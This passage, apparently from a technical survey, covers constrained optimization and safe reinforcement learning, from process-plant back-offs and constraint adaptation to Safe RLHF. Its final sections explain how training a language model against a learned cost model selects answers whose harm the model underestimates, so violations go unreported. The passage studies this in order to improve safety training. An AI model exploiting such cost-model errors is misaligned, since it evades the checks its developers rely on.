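If the first program cannot reduce the remaining constraint violation, the method stops and reports the problem as infeasible. It needs no separate restoration phase, and it converges quickly whether or not a feasible point exists.

A solver's report of infeasibility still applies only near the point where the solver stopped. In the example with x² ≥ 4, the violation has zero slope at x = 0, so a solver there could stop and report infeasibility, although x = 2 is feasible. An engineer who gets this report should try other starting points before relaxing any limits.

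### From iterates to policies

In reinforcement learning, the environment produces each next state, so every rollout (a recorded run of the policy) obeys the dynamics automatically, just as every iterate of a feasible-path method obeys the model equations. The agent therefore has no recycle loop to converge, but the designer must still decide whether each policy tried during training has to respect the limits.

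In *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe that constraint violations are harmless in simulation but can damage equipment or hurt people on a real robot. They add that methods based on CMDPs guarantee safety only at convergence, and only in probability. Methods from control theory can keep every step safe, but they need accurate models or hand-crafted functions and may restrict exploration too much.

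Noise makes either aim harder to achieve, and a learning system's cost estimates are always noisy. *A Noise Tolerant SQP Algorithm for Inequality Constrained Optimization* (2026) proves that, with noisy evaluations, the iterates return to a region near feasibility every time they leave it, but it does not prove that they stay there.

### CPO

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) introduced CPO, an early attempt to keep every policy of a deep learning run within its limits. Its update resembles an SQP step. Let g be the gradient of the return with respect to the policy's parameters, b the gradient of the cost return, and c the current cost return minus the cost limit. CPO chooses the parameter change Δθ that solves

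$$\max_{\Delta\theta} \; g^\top \Delta\theta \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + b^\top \Delta\theta \le 0, \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top H\, \Delta\theta \le \delta$$

The matrix H measures how much a parameter change alters the policy's choice of actions, and δ limits that change to a trust region. A line search then shortens the step if the sampled estimates of reward and cost do not confirm it.

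If the current policy violates the limit so badly that no step in the trust region can correct it, CPO takes a recovery step that ignores the reward and only reduces the cost. This step is the counterpart of restoration. In the recycle reactor, a feed of 2.4 gives a load of 4. If the feed may change by only 0.1 per update, the lowest load the linear model can predict is 3.5, which is still above the limit, so CPO would lower the feed by 0.1.

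The original CPO paper proves that an ideal version of the update improves the return and satisfies the constraints, but the practical algorithm only approximates that version. *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* (2024) explains that checking in advance whether a new policy is feasible is impractical, because it requires a precise estimate of the policy's cost from data that other policies produced. CPO instead uses data from the current policy, which gives accurate estimates only for small policy changes.

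The linear approximation also introduces error. From a feed of 1.6, the full linearized step overshoots the load ceiling by 0.27. If no step may exceed 0.2, the reactor takes three steps to reach the ceiling, but the overshoot falls to 0.014 because the error shrinks roughly with the square of the step. A trust region therefore reduces the violation but doesn't eliminate it. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes CPO as bounding the worst-case violation at each update, which is a weaker guarantee than preventing violations.

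The cost estimates can also be too low, a problem that *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* addresses. The line search cannot detect this error because it relies on the same estimates. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) improves another part of the method. It first takes a step to increase reward and then projects the policy back onto the constraint, so each update's problem has a solution.

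### Safe updates with a curvature allowance

Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method called RL-SGF that should return a safe policy whenever the developer stops it. In the notation used for CPO, with the limit satisfied when c is zero or negative, it solves

$$\max_{\Delta\theta} \; g^\top \Delta\theta - \frac{\|\Delta\theta\|^2}{2h} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha h\, c + b^\top \Delta\theta + \frac{\|\Delta\theta\|^2}{2h} \le 0$$

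where h is a step size and α sets how fast the policy may approach the limit.

The squared term in the constraint accounts for curvature, as LB-SGD's smoothness constant does, whereas CPO's linear constraint leaves it out. If h is small enough, the new value of c is at most (1 − αh) times the old one, so a policy that starts inside the limit stays inside. With h = 0.3 and α = 1, the recycle reactor's load goes from 2 to 2.27 and then 2.48, and each step covers less than 30% of the remaining distance to the limit.

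The update also has a simple formula, a primal-dual step that recalculates the multiplier and step size each time so that the next policy is feasible. The developer doesn't have to choose an initial multiplier.

This guarantee assumes exact values for c, g and b. Mestres and colleagues prove that, with sampled values, the next policy is safe with any chosen probability if the method runs enough episodes. Close to the limit, halving the distance to it requires roughly four times as many episodes. The probability applies to each update separately, so even at 99.9%, the guarantee would allow an average of 1.5 unsafe policies in 1,500 updates.

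RL-SGF was tested on a task in which an agent moves toward a target around five obstacles. The agent was a simple moving point in one version and a two-wheeled robot in the other. The primal-dual method was run with two initial values of its multiplier, and each setting was run with five seeds. The table gives the share of policies during training whose estimated cost was within the limit, and the average return over the last 100 updates.

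| Method | Point: safe policies | Point: return | Robot: safe policies | Robot: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primal-dual, multiplier starts at 0 | 26.68% | −52.99 | 2.17% | −60.54 |
| Primal-dual, multiplier starts at 4 | 85.37% | −55.53 | 83.28% | −60.66 |
| CPO | 99.88% | −41.33 | 99.72% | −61.52 |
| RL-SGF | 99.96% | −39.95 | 99.83% | −48.01 |

The gap between the primal-dual method and the other two is large, but CPO and RL-SGF differ little in safety. For the point agent, CPO produced about 9 unsafe policies out of 7,500 and RL-SGF about 3. RL-SGF has a clearer advantage over CPO in its return on the robot task. CPO also ran with a simplified H that treats all parameters alike, which may have held it back.

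The number of episodes per update mattered less than expected from the theory. With only 10 episodes per update, fewer than 0.4% of policies were unsafe, and with 400, none were.

However, a "safe" policy here is one that meets a limit on an average cost. Mestres and colleagues chose the cost so that, as the discount factor approaches 1, meeting the limit implies that a run is collision-free with probability above 1 − βT. In the experiment with the point, β was 0.01 and T was 50 steps, so the formula guarantees only 50%. In the one with the robot, β was 0.05, and the formula guarantees nothing. The actual collision rates may have been far lower than these bounds allow, but the constraint alone does not ensure that.

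### The price of safe iterates

All these methods work best from a safe initial policy, which may be hard to find. For the moving point, Mestres and colleagues built an initial policy that steers away from every obstacle. For the robot, the only safe policy they could easily construct was to stand still, so they started from random, usually unsafe policies and relied on the method to make them safe. RL-SGF and CPO both did this much faster than the primal-dual method, but the early policies would still have been unacceptable on a real robot.

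Keeping every iterate safe also takes more time and data. Steps must be short enough for the approximations to hold, and each policy must run for enough episodes to establish that the next one will be safe. In Magliano and colleagues' earlier work, a layer that corrected unsafe actions slowed learning, particularly in the first epochs, partly because it also restrained actions leading away from a limit. Their new version leaves those actions unchanged.

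Requiring feasible intermediate steps may also make the final result worse. Suppose a reactor vibrates dangerously at loads between 2 and 2.5. A method that starts at a load of 1 and moves in small, safe steps will stop at 2, with a profit of 16. The optimum, at a load of 3 with a profit of 21, is also safe, but the path to it crosses the forbidden range. A method that is allowed to violate limits along the way can reach it. This doesn't always happen. In the navigation tests, the method with the most safe policies also earned the highest return.

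### Choosing for a given training run

If training takes place in a simulator and only the final policy will be deployed, keeping the intermediate policies within the safety limits has no safety benefit. The developer can use whichever method finds the best final policy, even if earlier policies violate the limits. The developer should still check the final policy before deploying it, because a primal-dual run can end on a policy that violates them.

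Even in a simulator, a deadline may force someone to stop the run and use its latest result, as in MPC. In that case, the program should either keep every iterate feasible or save the best feasible one found so far. For a plant model, an iterate is feasible when it satisfies both the model equations and the limits.

On live equipment or with real users, every policy tried must respect the limits, including small variations used only to estimate a gradient. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that Lagrangian training does not replace safeguards during both training and deployment of physical systems. The same reasoning applies to a language model whose answers people read during training, or one that can act on outside systems, even if the developer considers the run an experiment.

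Developers can often do most of the learning in a simulator, where iterates need not be safe, and use the result as the starting policy for a shorter and more careful run on the real system. Magliano and colleagues report that the framework they extend has already fine-tuned robot air hockey policies in the real world. The starting policy should leave some margin from its limit, because a feasible plan can still lead to a violation, as when the MPC controller planned for an outflow of 5.65 and got 5.81.

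## Setting safety margins and correcting limits with measurements

Part of the error between a plant's planned and actual operating points fluctuates because of disturbances and sensor noise. Engineers leave a safety margin for this part. Another part persists because the model is wrong. A larger margin could cover this too, but it would reduce profit for as long as the plant ran, so engineers try to measure the persistent error and correct the limit in the optimizer.

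### What a back-off costs

A back-off b tightens the limit g(x) ≤ 0 to

$$g(x) + b \le 0$$

The reactor's most profitable permitted load is its limit of 3. Suppose the actual load differs from the target by a normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. With a target of 3, the load exceeds the limit half the time. The error is greater than 1.645 standard deviations only 5% of the time, so lowering the target by a back-off of 0.165 keeps the load within the limit 95% of the time. Profit at the new target of 2.835 is 0.69 lower than at 3. Nearly all of this loss comes from the Lagrange multiplier of 4 times the back-off, which is 0.66.

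| Time within the limit | Back-off | Profit lost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.165 | 0.69 |
| 99% | 0.233 | 0.98 |
| 99.9% | 0.309 | 1.33 |

The last row depends on how often very large errors occur, and engineers have little data on them. If such errors are more common than the normal curve implies, 0.309 is too small.

The percentages also refer to single moments. If a batch has 12 steps with independent errors, a back-off of 0.165 keeps only 0.95¹² = 54% of batches within the limit throughout. Raising that to 95% takes a back-off of 0.263 and costs 1.12. (Errors in a real batch tend to persist from one step to the next, so a somewhat smaller back-off would do.)

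Halving the standard deviation to 0.05 halves the back-off and reduces the loss from 0.69 to 0.34. If the setpoint stayed fixed, the steadier load would raise average profit by less than 0.01, so almost all the gain comes from moving the setpoint. This is why engineers reduce variation first and then move the setpoint closer to the limit, as Richalet and colleagues argued in 1978.

The best back-off depends on the plant's dynamics, the expected disturbances and the control system, according to *A mixed-integer formulation for back-off under constrained predictive control*. It therefore makes sense to choose the operating point and the controller together, as *Profitable and dynamically feasible operating point selection for constrained processes* (2014) does to reduce the economic loss at a given confidence level. Magbool Jan and Narasimhan (2024) apply a similar idea to MPC, designing the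 controller to minimize variation in the variables at active limits while keeping the other variables feasible.

A controller often steadies one variable by letting another vary more. Suppose two limits have multipliers of 4 and 1, and both variables have a standard deviation of 0.1. To a first approximation, 95% back-offs from both limits worsen the objective by 1.645 × (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.82. If the controller halves the variation at the limit with the larger multiplier and doubles it at the other, the loss falls to 0.66.

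Developers can also use a back-off in constrained learning, an option Spoor and colleagues raised. If final costs vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 and must stay below 25 with 95% probability, the training target should be about 20.

### Adding the measured error to the limit

Suppose the reactor runs hotter than its model predicts and reaches its temperature ceiling at a load of 2.8. A controller with the 95% back-off still targets a load of 2.835, so the reactor exceeds the ceiling 64% of the time.

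Constraint adaptation removes this persistent error. The engineer runs the plant at the model's optimum x_k, measures the constrained quantity, adds the difference between measurement and prediction to the modeled limit, and solves again:

$$g(x) + \varepsilon_k \le 0, \qquad \varepsilon_k = g_p(x_k) - g(x_k)$$

Here g_p is the plant's constraint function. At a load of 3, the model predicts a constraint value of 0, but the measured value is 0.2. The corrected limit is x − 3 + 0.2 ≤ 0, so the next load is 2.8.

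Engineers often filter the correction, which means that they apply only a fraction K of each new observation:

$$\varepsilon_k = (1-K)\,\varepsilon_{k-1} + K\,\big[g_p(x_k) - g(x_k)\big]$$

With K = 0.5, the load falls from 3 to 2.9, 2.85 and then 2.825, so the reactor violates its limit at every step.

The filter is useful when the model also has the wrong slope. Suppose the plant's reading still reaches the limit at 2.8 but rises 2.5 times as fast with load as the model predicts. Full corrections then give loads of 3, 2.5, 3.25 and 2.13. The swings keep growing because the correction is too strong for the system, as can happen with dual ascent. With K = 0.5, the loads are 3, 2.75, 2.81 and 2.80.

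Marchetti, Chachuat and Bonvin, in *Real-Time Optimization of Continuous Processes via Constraints Adaptation*, state that the plant respects all its limits once the method has converged. At convergence, the next operating point is the same as the last one, where the corrected model gives exactly the measured value. The optimizer has kept the corrected value at or below zero, so the measured value is also at or below zero. This holds however wrong the model is, but it does not guarantee that the run converges or that earlier operating points respect the limits.

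An engineer can reduce the risk by making the first correction deliberately pessimistic. If it is 0.5, the original reactor starts at 2.5 and the half-strength filter takes it to 2.65, 2.73 and 2.76, all within the limit. Marchetti, Chachuat and Bonvin (2008) also add a controller that keeps the plant at the active limits. Constraint adaptation identifies these limits, and the controller's setpoints move gradually so that the plant does not violate them on the way.

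### Correcting the slopes as well

Chachuat, Marchetti and Bonvin (2008) observe in *Process Optimization via Constraints Adaptation* that for many problems, most of the possible gain comes from activating the right set of limits. When there are as many active limits as free quantities, the limits determine the operating point, so an error in the profit model does not change it.

Constraint adaptation can miss the best load when the model's profit function is wrong. Suppose a worn catalyst lowers the reactor's true profit at load x to 5x − x², while the model still uses 10x − x². The best load is now 2.5, with a profit of 6.25. Constraint adaptation stays at the corrected ceiling of 2.8, where profit is 6.16, because the model predicts that profit is still rising there.

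The traditional remedy is to refit the model to each new measurement. Suppose the model predicts a profit of 10x − θx² at load x, and θ is chosen to match the plant's latest measured profit. Refitting at a load of 2.8 gives θ = 2.79, which puts the model's optimum at a load of 1.79. Repeating this gives loads of 1.32, 1.04 and so on toward zero, even though the model matches the latest measurement exactly each time. Setting θ = 2 would give the right optimum, but refitting rejects this value because the model would then predict a profit of 12.5 there instead of the actual 6.25. *Simultaneous model identification and optimization in presence of model-plant mismatch* (2015) describes the general problem, which is that refitting can settle at a point where the plant's measured slopes show that improvement is still possible.

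Modifier adaptation leaves the model's parameters alone and corrects the optimization problem. *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (2021) emphasizes that the method does not learn a better model of the plant. It adds terms to the objective and the limits so that their values and slopes match the plant's at the current point:

$$\max_x \; f(x) + (\lambda_k^f)^\top (x - x_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x) + \varepsilon_k + (\lambda_k^g)^\top (x - x_k) \le 0$$

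Each λ is the plant's measured slope minus the model's slope at x_k. At a load of 2.8, the plant's profit changes by −0.6 per unit of load, while the model predicts +4.4, so λ for the objective is −5. The corrected objective peaks at 2.5, and one correction is enough.

If the iterations converge, the corrected problem and the plant have the same constraint values and slopes at the final point, so that point satisfies the plant's Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions. Marchetti, François and colleagues, in *Modifier Adaptation for Real-Time Optimization*, describe this as reaching plant optimality even when the model has the wrong structure. For a non-convex plant, the final point may still not be the best one. As with constraint adaptation, the plant can violate limits before convergence, and the run may fail to converge. *On the Equivalence Between the Modifier-Adaptation and Trust-Region Frameworks*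 (2013) shows that, without constraints, basic modifier adaptation is a simplified trust-region method, and uses trust-region theory to design a version that converges from any starting point.

The slopes are hard to measure. The obvious way is to run the plant at two nearby loads and divide the difference in profit by the difference in load. If each profit reading has a standard deviation of 0.1, two loads 0.1 apart give a slope with a standard deviation of 1.4, more than twice the size of the example's slope of −0.6. Loads 0.5 apart reduce the standard deviation to 0.28, but the curvature of the profit function then introduces an error of 0.5. A plant with ten free quantities needs at least eleven operating points for each set of slopes, and it has to settle at each one.

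### Keeping every plant experiment feasible

In *Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility and Optimality of Real-Time Optimization Schemes*, Bunin, François and Bonvin (2013) treat each new operating point as an experiment and look for conditions that keep every experiment within the limits. They call fixed back-offs and fixed caps on how far the plant may move at once ad hoc, because neither guarantees feasibility. Worst-case and probabilistic methods have a better theoretical basis, but they usually assume that the model's equations have the right form and only its parameters are uncertain.

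Their own condition can be added to any real-time optimization (RTO) algorithm. The algorithm proposes a target x\*, and the plant moves only a fraction K of the way there:

$$K \le \min_j \; \frac{-g_{p,j}(x_k)}{\sum_i \kappa_{ji}\,|x_i^* - x_{k,i}|}$$

The numerator is the measured distance to limit j. The Lipschitz constant κ_ji is an upper bound on how much the constraint value can change per unit change in input i anywhere in the operating range. The denominator is therefore the most the constraint value could rise on the way to the target.

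Suppose the reactor's true ceiling is 2.8, the true slope is 1, and the engineer uses a slope bound of 1.25. The uncorrected model keeps giving a target load of 3. At a load of 2, the distance to the ceiling is 0.8 and the worst possible rise from a full move to the target is 1.25, so the plant moves 64% of the way, to 2.64. The next loads are 2.768 and 2.794. Each step covers 80% of the remaining distance to the ceiling, so the load never crosses it even though the target is above it.

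The guarantee holds only if the starting point is strictly inside the limits, each constraint is measured exactly, and the bounds hold over the whole operating range. With a bound of 0.8, which is below the true slope, the first step would take the reactor to 3. Bunin and colleagues define a separate constant for each input because engineers can judge such numbers from experience. In a stirred tank, for example, one constant is the most the reactor temperature can rise for each degree the jacket temperature rises.

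Keeping every step feasible does not guarantee that the plant reaches an optimum, because the permitted step shrinks to zero next to a limit. With several inputs, the plant can get stuck there even if the algorithm proposes the true optimum every time, since the straight line to the optimum may cross a forbidden region. Bunin and colleagues therefore replace the target with the nearest one whose direction leads away from every almost active limit and improves the objective. They also cap the step so that the objective actually improves. If the slopes are exact, the plant then reaches a point that satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions using only feasible experiments.

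The second part of Bunin and colleagues' work handles imperfect measurements by replacing each constraint value with an upper bound, the reading plus three standard deviations of the noise. If this bound is not inside the limit, the method keeps the plant where it is and takes another measurement. Suppose the reactor is at 2.7, its ceiling is 2.8, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. Three standard deviations is 0.15 for one reading, which is more than the 0.1 available, so the plant may not move. For the average of nine readings it is 0.05, which typically leaves 0.05 for the next step.

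This caution slows the search. In one of two simulated test problems, noise with a standard deviation of 0.4% of the constraint's range quadrupled the optimality loss of modifier adaptation. Errors in the slopes don't cause limit violations, because the step condition doesn't use those slopes, but they can send the plant in the wrong direction. At the highest level of slope noise, 11 of 15 runs on the same problem got stuck beside a limit before coming near the optimum.

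The bounds can also fail by chance. When Bunin and colleagues extended one noisy run from 100 to 500 iterations, the plant came closer to the optimum, but the last operating points slightly violated the limit. Each bound had a confidence of 99.85%. If failures were independent, at least one of 500 such bounds would fail in 53% of runs. A higher confidence level would make failures less likely, but the plant would move more slowly.

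### Safe Bayesian optimization

Bayesian optimization uses a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, in place of fixed Lipschitz constants. For each untested operating point, a Gaussian process gives a predicted value and a standard deviation that grows with distance from the tested points. Safe Bayesian optimization tries a point only if a pessimistic estimate, such as the predicted value plus two standard deviations, meets the limit.

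Suppose the model predicts constraint values of −0.20 ± 0.05 at a load of 2.6 and −0.10 ± 0.07 at 2.7. Adding twice the uncertainty gives pessimistic values of −0.10 and +0.04, so the optimizer may try 2.6 but not 2.7. If the result at 2.6 reduces the uncertainty at 2.7 to 0.03, the pessimistic value there falls to −0.04 and the optimizer may try 2.7 next. The permitted region grows outward from a safe start, as it does with the method of Bunin and colleagues.

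The standard deviations depend on how smooth the constraint function is assumed to be. If the plant's temperature can rise more sharply than the model assumes, the standard deviations are too small and an experiment predicted to be safe can cross the limit. *Real-Time Optimization Meets Bayesian Optimization and Derivative-Free Optimization* (2020) combines modifier adaptation with Bayesian optimization and methods that search without estimating slopes. This lets an engineer use an imperfect process model instead of learning everything from plant experiments.

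### Back-offs for learned policies

Process engineers brought back-offs into reinforcement learning around 2020. A back-off changes the policy that training produces, which changes how much the plant varies and thus how large the back-off should be. Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, search for the back-off and retrain the policy at each trial value. Instead of limiting the expected cost, they require a whole batch to stay within all its limits with a chosen probability. The method has four steps:

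1. Train a policy without back-offs.
2. Simulate many batches. For each limit and time step, set the initial back-off to the difference between a high percentile of the constraint value and its mean.
3. Multiply the back-offs for each limit by an adjustable factor, retrain the policy with a penalty for violating the tightened limits, and simulate again.
4. Use Bayesian optimization to choose new factors until a lower confidence bound on the share of compliant batches matches the target.

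The lower bound accounts for chance in the simulations. To be 99% confident that at least 99% of all batches comply, an engineer can accept at most 2 violations in 1,000 simulated batches. This confidence applies when a single policy is tested on a fresh set of batches. When a search tests many policies, one is more likely to pass by chance, so the final policy needs a separate test on new batches.

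Petsagkourakis and colleagues simulated a bioreactor in which cyanobacteria make phycocyanin, a natural colorant. The policy sets the light intensity and the nitrate inflow to maximize the final phycocyanin concentration. The nitrate concentration and the ratio of phycocyanin to biomass both have upper limits. In one test, the simulator used known equations with uncertain parameters. In another, it used a Gaussian process fitted to data from eight batches.

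*Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (Pan, Petsagkourakis et al., 2020) adds back-offs to Q-learning, in which a network predicts the total future reward of each action. Another network for each constraint predicts that constraint's worst value over the rest of the batch. At each step, an evolutionary search looks for the action with the highest predicted reward among those for which every predicted worst value, plus its back-off, is at most zero.

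They tune the back-offs with Broyden's method, which finds where a function equals zero by drawing straight lines through earlier results. With a single back-off, this is the secant method. In the reactor, back-offs of 0.1 and 0.2 keep the load within its limit 84.1% and 97.7% of the time. A line through these two results reaches 95% at a back-off of 0.180. Two more rounds give 0.159 and then 0.165, the correct value. The results are much noisier when they come from simulated batches.

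Pan and colleagues tested the method on the same bioreactor and on a semi-batch reactor with limits of 420 K on temperature and 800 liters on volume. The table gives the share of simulated batches that violated at least one limit.

| Test | Target | Without back-off | With back-off | Product lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petsagkourakis and colleagues: bioreactor, known equations | 1% | 49% | 0% | 2% |
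| Petsagkourakis and colleagues: bioreactor, fitted model | 5% | 76% | 3% | 11% |
| Pan and colleagues: bioreactor | 1% | 82% | 1% | 2% |
| Pan and colleagues: semi-batch reactor | 10% | 44% | 9% | 22% |

Two of the violation rates without back-off are well above one half, which is possible because a batch has two limits and many time steps. If half of all batches broke each of two independent limits, 75% would break at least one. The amount of product lost to back-off varies widely. In the bioreactor with known equations, back-off made violations rare with only a small loss of product, while the semi-batch reactor lost more than a fifth of its product and still broke a limit in 9% of batches.

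Pan and colleagues also ran MPC with a nonlinear model. It violated a limit in 53% of bioreactor batches and 66% of semi-batch runs. Compared with Q-learning without back-offs, it made slightly less product in the bioreactor and slightly more in the semi-batch reactor. The comparison is unfair to MPC, because the controller used the nominal parameters and had no back-off, which an engineer could have added. Q-learning was clearly faster, taking 0.03 seconds to choose an action in the semi-batch reactor, compared with 0.4 seconds for MPC.

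A follow-up, *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2021), again uses Bayesian optimization to tune the back-off multipliers. It first trains an unconstrained policy, then uses that policy to initialize each constrained one.

All these policies learned in simulators. Pan and colleagues' settings for the bioreactor allow 200,000 training batches of 240 hours each, which would take about 5,500 years in one real bioreactor. The violation rates therefore apply to the simulator, and they could be much worse in a plant if the simulator's model has a persistent error. Pan and colleagues propose to continue training on the plant after deployment but did not test this.

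### Gaussian processes with MPC

More recent work uses learning to improve MPC itself. A short prediction horizon makes MPC fast but leaves out later costs. *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning-Augmented Model Predictive Control with Gaussian Process Postdecision State-Value* (Li and Lee, 2026) trains a Gaussian process on simulated runs with disturbances to predict the cost beyond the horizon. The controller's objective includes this predicted cost plus a multiple of the prediction's standard deviation, so the controller avoids states whose later cost is uncertain.

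On a simulated stirred-tank reactor, adding the learned cost to the MPC reduced the squared tracking error by an average of 80.5% over five random seeds, so the typical error fell by about 56%. The back-off could shrink by the same percentage if all of the error were random variation around a setpoint near a limit. Some of the error probably comes from following setpoint changes, though, and that part would not affect the back-off.

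The method does not include a back-off. It applies its limits to predictions that leave out disturbances, and Li and Lee point out that this does not guarantee the plant will meet them when disturbances occur. In their tests, the concentrations stayed well inside their bounds, so the results provide little evidence about operation close to a limit. Li and Lee also warn that the Gaussian process's standard deviation does not measure the difference between the simulator and the plant. More simulated runs reduce the sampling error, but detecting errors in the simulator requires plant data.

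### A reading to correct against

Engineers can detect such an error from plant data only if the instrument is accurate. If the reactor's thermometer reads low by the equivalent of 0.1 units of load, constraint adaptation converges to a load of 2.9, where the reading is at the limit but the reactor is permanently 0.1 units over it. Averaging more readings does not help, because they all contain the same error. An engineer has to find the error by calibrating the thermometer against another instrument, or add a back-off large enough to cover it.

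With a reliable sensor, constraint adaptation also works for a learned policy. If a robot's policy has an average cost of 25 in the simulator and 31 in reality, and the limit is 25, the developer can retrain it with a simulator limit of 19 and measure again. There is no such sensor for a language model's harmfulness. If developers use the learned cost model's score as both the prediction and the measurement, the correction is always zero, no matter how wrong the cost model is.

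## Using a cost model that was itself learned

Qin and Badgwell report that most MPC applications up to the time of their survey used linear models fitted to data from plant tests rather than models derived from known equations. In such a test, engineers typically step each input 8 to 15 times over as many as 15 days. The fitted model mainly interpolates between test points, so Qin and Badgwell warn against expecting accurate predictions beyond the range of the data.

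Neural networks can be especially unreliable outside the range of their training data. In the common sigmoid type, the slope of the prediction falls to zero there, so the model predicts that the controller's moves have no effect. A product called Aspen Target therefore calculates a confidence index as it runs, and gradually switches off the neural part of its model when the index is low. Another product, Process Perfecter, bounds the model's slopes.

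Both fields rely on fitted models. A learned cost model for harmful text is harder to use safely than a fitted model in the process industries because its scale is arbitrary, no instrument can check its output, and training strongly pushes the policy toward text whose cost the model underestimates.

### What a learned cost measures

Developers often fit cost models to comparisons between pairs of answers. In the Bradley-Terry model, only the difference between two costs matters, so costs of 101 and 100 fit the comparisons as well as costs of 1 and 0. Comparisons alone therefore cannot determine which answers should fall within a cost limit of zero. A reactor's temperature limit, by contrast, depends on what the vessel and the reaction can tolerate.

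The cost model in HC-RLHF, the method from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, learns only from comparisons, yet training must keep the average cost at or below zero. The researchers also tried stricter limits, down to −12, but none of these limits corresponds to a known amount of harm.

A plant also has sensors, and most industrial controllers use each new reading to correct later predictions, much as constraint adaptation does. If the sensor for a less important variable fails, some controllers substitute the model's prediction and so have no feedback for that variable. If a critical sensor fails, two of the products in Qin and Badgwell's survey switch off immediately. A training run that uses a learned cost model in place of a measurement of harm is like a controller whose critical sensor never worked, because it has no measurements to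 correct the model's predictions.

The labels are another source of error. In the paper that introduced *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) began with about 200 candidate annotators and kept the 70 who passed a test, but these annotators agreed with one another on safety only 66.5% of the time. Averaging many people's judgments gives the typical opinion of that group under those instructions, which may differ from the true safety cost.

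Different labeling instructions can produce very different cost models. Dai and colleagues' annotators labeled an answer safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) labeled an answer unsafe if it contained information that could help someone cause harm, whatever the user's intent. When they scored the same 1,000 answers with both cost models, their own classified 786 as safe and the older one classified 94 as safe. Human experts judged 714 of the 786 to be safe, so the older model had classified at least 620 of those 714 as unsafe. The older model also gave a high harm score to a refusal that described social engineering as "dangerous and unethical", apparently because of those words.

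### How an optimizer selects errors

Suppose 100 candidate policies each exceed a limit by 0.3, and the cost model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. A candidate passes if the model underestimates its cost by at least 0.3, or 1.5 standard deviations. Each candidate has a 6.7% chance of passing, so about seven pass on average, and the chance that at least one passes is 99.9%.

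The model is unbiased over all 100 candidates, but it underestimates the cost of those that pass by 0.39 on average. An optimizer that considers only passing candidates therefore relies on estimates that are too low on average, while the reported violation stays at zero.

A wider search also finds larger violations. A candidate that exceeds the limit by 0.6 has a 0.13% chance of passing. Among 100 such candidates, there is a 13% chance that at least one passes, but among 10,000, about 13 do. If breaking the limit brings more reward, the optimizer will choose these candidates over ones with smaller violations.

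During training, the search also changes the data, because a policy that finds a type of answer that scores well gives that type more often. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) explain in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that a reward model learns from the starting policy's answers but then scores the answers of a policy that has moved away from that starting point. The same happens to a cost model.

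### A reactor with a learned limit

A misleading slope can make matters worse. Suppose that nobody knows the reactor's true violation, x − 3, and that a fitted model predicts

$$\hat c(x) = \frac{(x-3)(4.5-x)}{1.5}$$

| Load | True violation | Predicted violation |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | −0.5 | −0.67 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | −0.67 |

The model has the right value and slope at the limit, but it wrongly predicts that loads above 4.5 are safe. Every method of enforcing the limit inherits this error:

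- **Fixed penalty.** At a load of 5, the profit has its maximum of 25 and the predicted violation is negative. The penalty there is zero, however large its weight.
- **Lagrange multiplier.** With a multiplier of 0, the best load is 5. Since the model predicts no violation, the multiplier stays at 0 and the run converges in the first round.
- **Barrier function.** A run that starts at 5 treats 4.5 as the edge of the permitted region, so the barrier pushes the load upward.

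At a load of 4, the predicted violation falls as the load rises, so a larger multiplier pushes the load higher and further from the true limit.

A barrier method that starts at a load of 2 and takes short steps would stay below 3, because the model is accurate there. But if the model placed the limit itself at 3.3, all three methods could settle at or near 3.3 and report no violation.

### Safe RLHF

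Safe RLHF was the first method to combine constrained reinforcement learning with human feedback on language models. Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and repeated four steps three times:

1. Generate three to six answers to each prompt.
2. Ask annotators to label each answer as safe or unsafe, and to rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.
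3. Fit a reward model to the helpfulness rankings and a cost model to the harmlessness rankings and labels.
4. Train the language model to maximize reward while the average cost stays below a limit.

With separate rankings, annotators didn't have to decide whether a helpful but dangerous answer was better overall than a refusal. The labels give the cost scale a zero. Let y_w be the more harmful of two answers, y_l the less harmful one, and s either +1 for a harmful answer or −1 for a harmless one. The cost model C minimizes

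$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_w C(y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_l C(y_l)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function. The first term fits the ranking. The other two push harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it.

The limit on the average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. The stricter limit works like a back-off. According to the model, an answer with a cost of −3 has a 95% chance of being harmless.

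The multiplier λ follows

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,\big(\bar C_k - d\big)$$

where C̄ is a moving average of the cost model's scores, d is the limit and α is a step size. This rule keeps the multiplier positive and makes its relative change larger when it is already large. With α = 0.04 and an average cost 1 above the limit, a multiplier of 1 rises by 4%, and a multiplier of 10 by 49%.

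Annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers on the evaluation prompts to be harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. Human raters also found the final model more helpful. This is stronger evidence than a fall in predicted cost, because people judged the answers themselves. *BeaverTails*, an earlier paper on the dataset behind this work, illustrated the improvement with scores from a fixed cost model. Such scores cannot show whether the answers became less harmful or only received better scores from the cost model.

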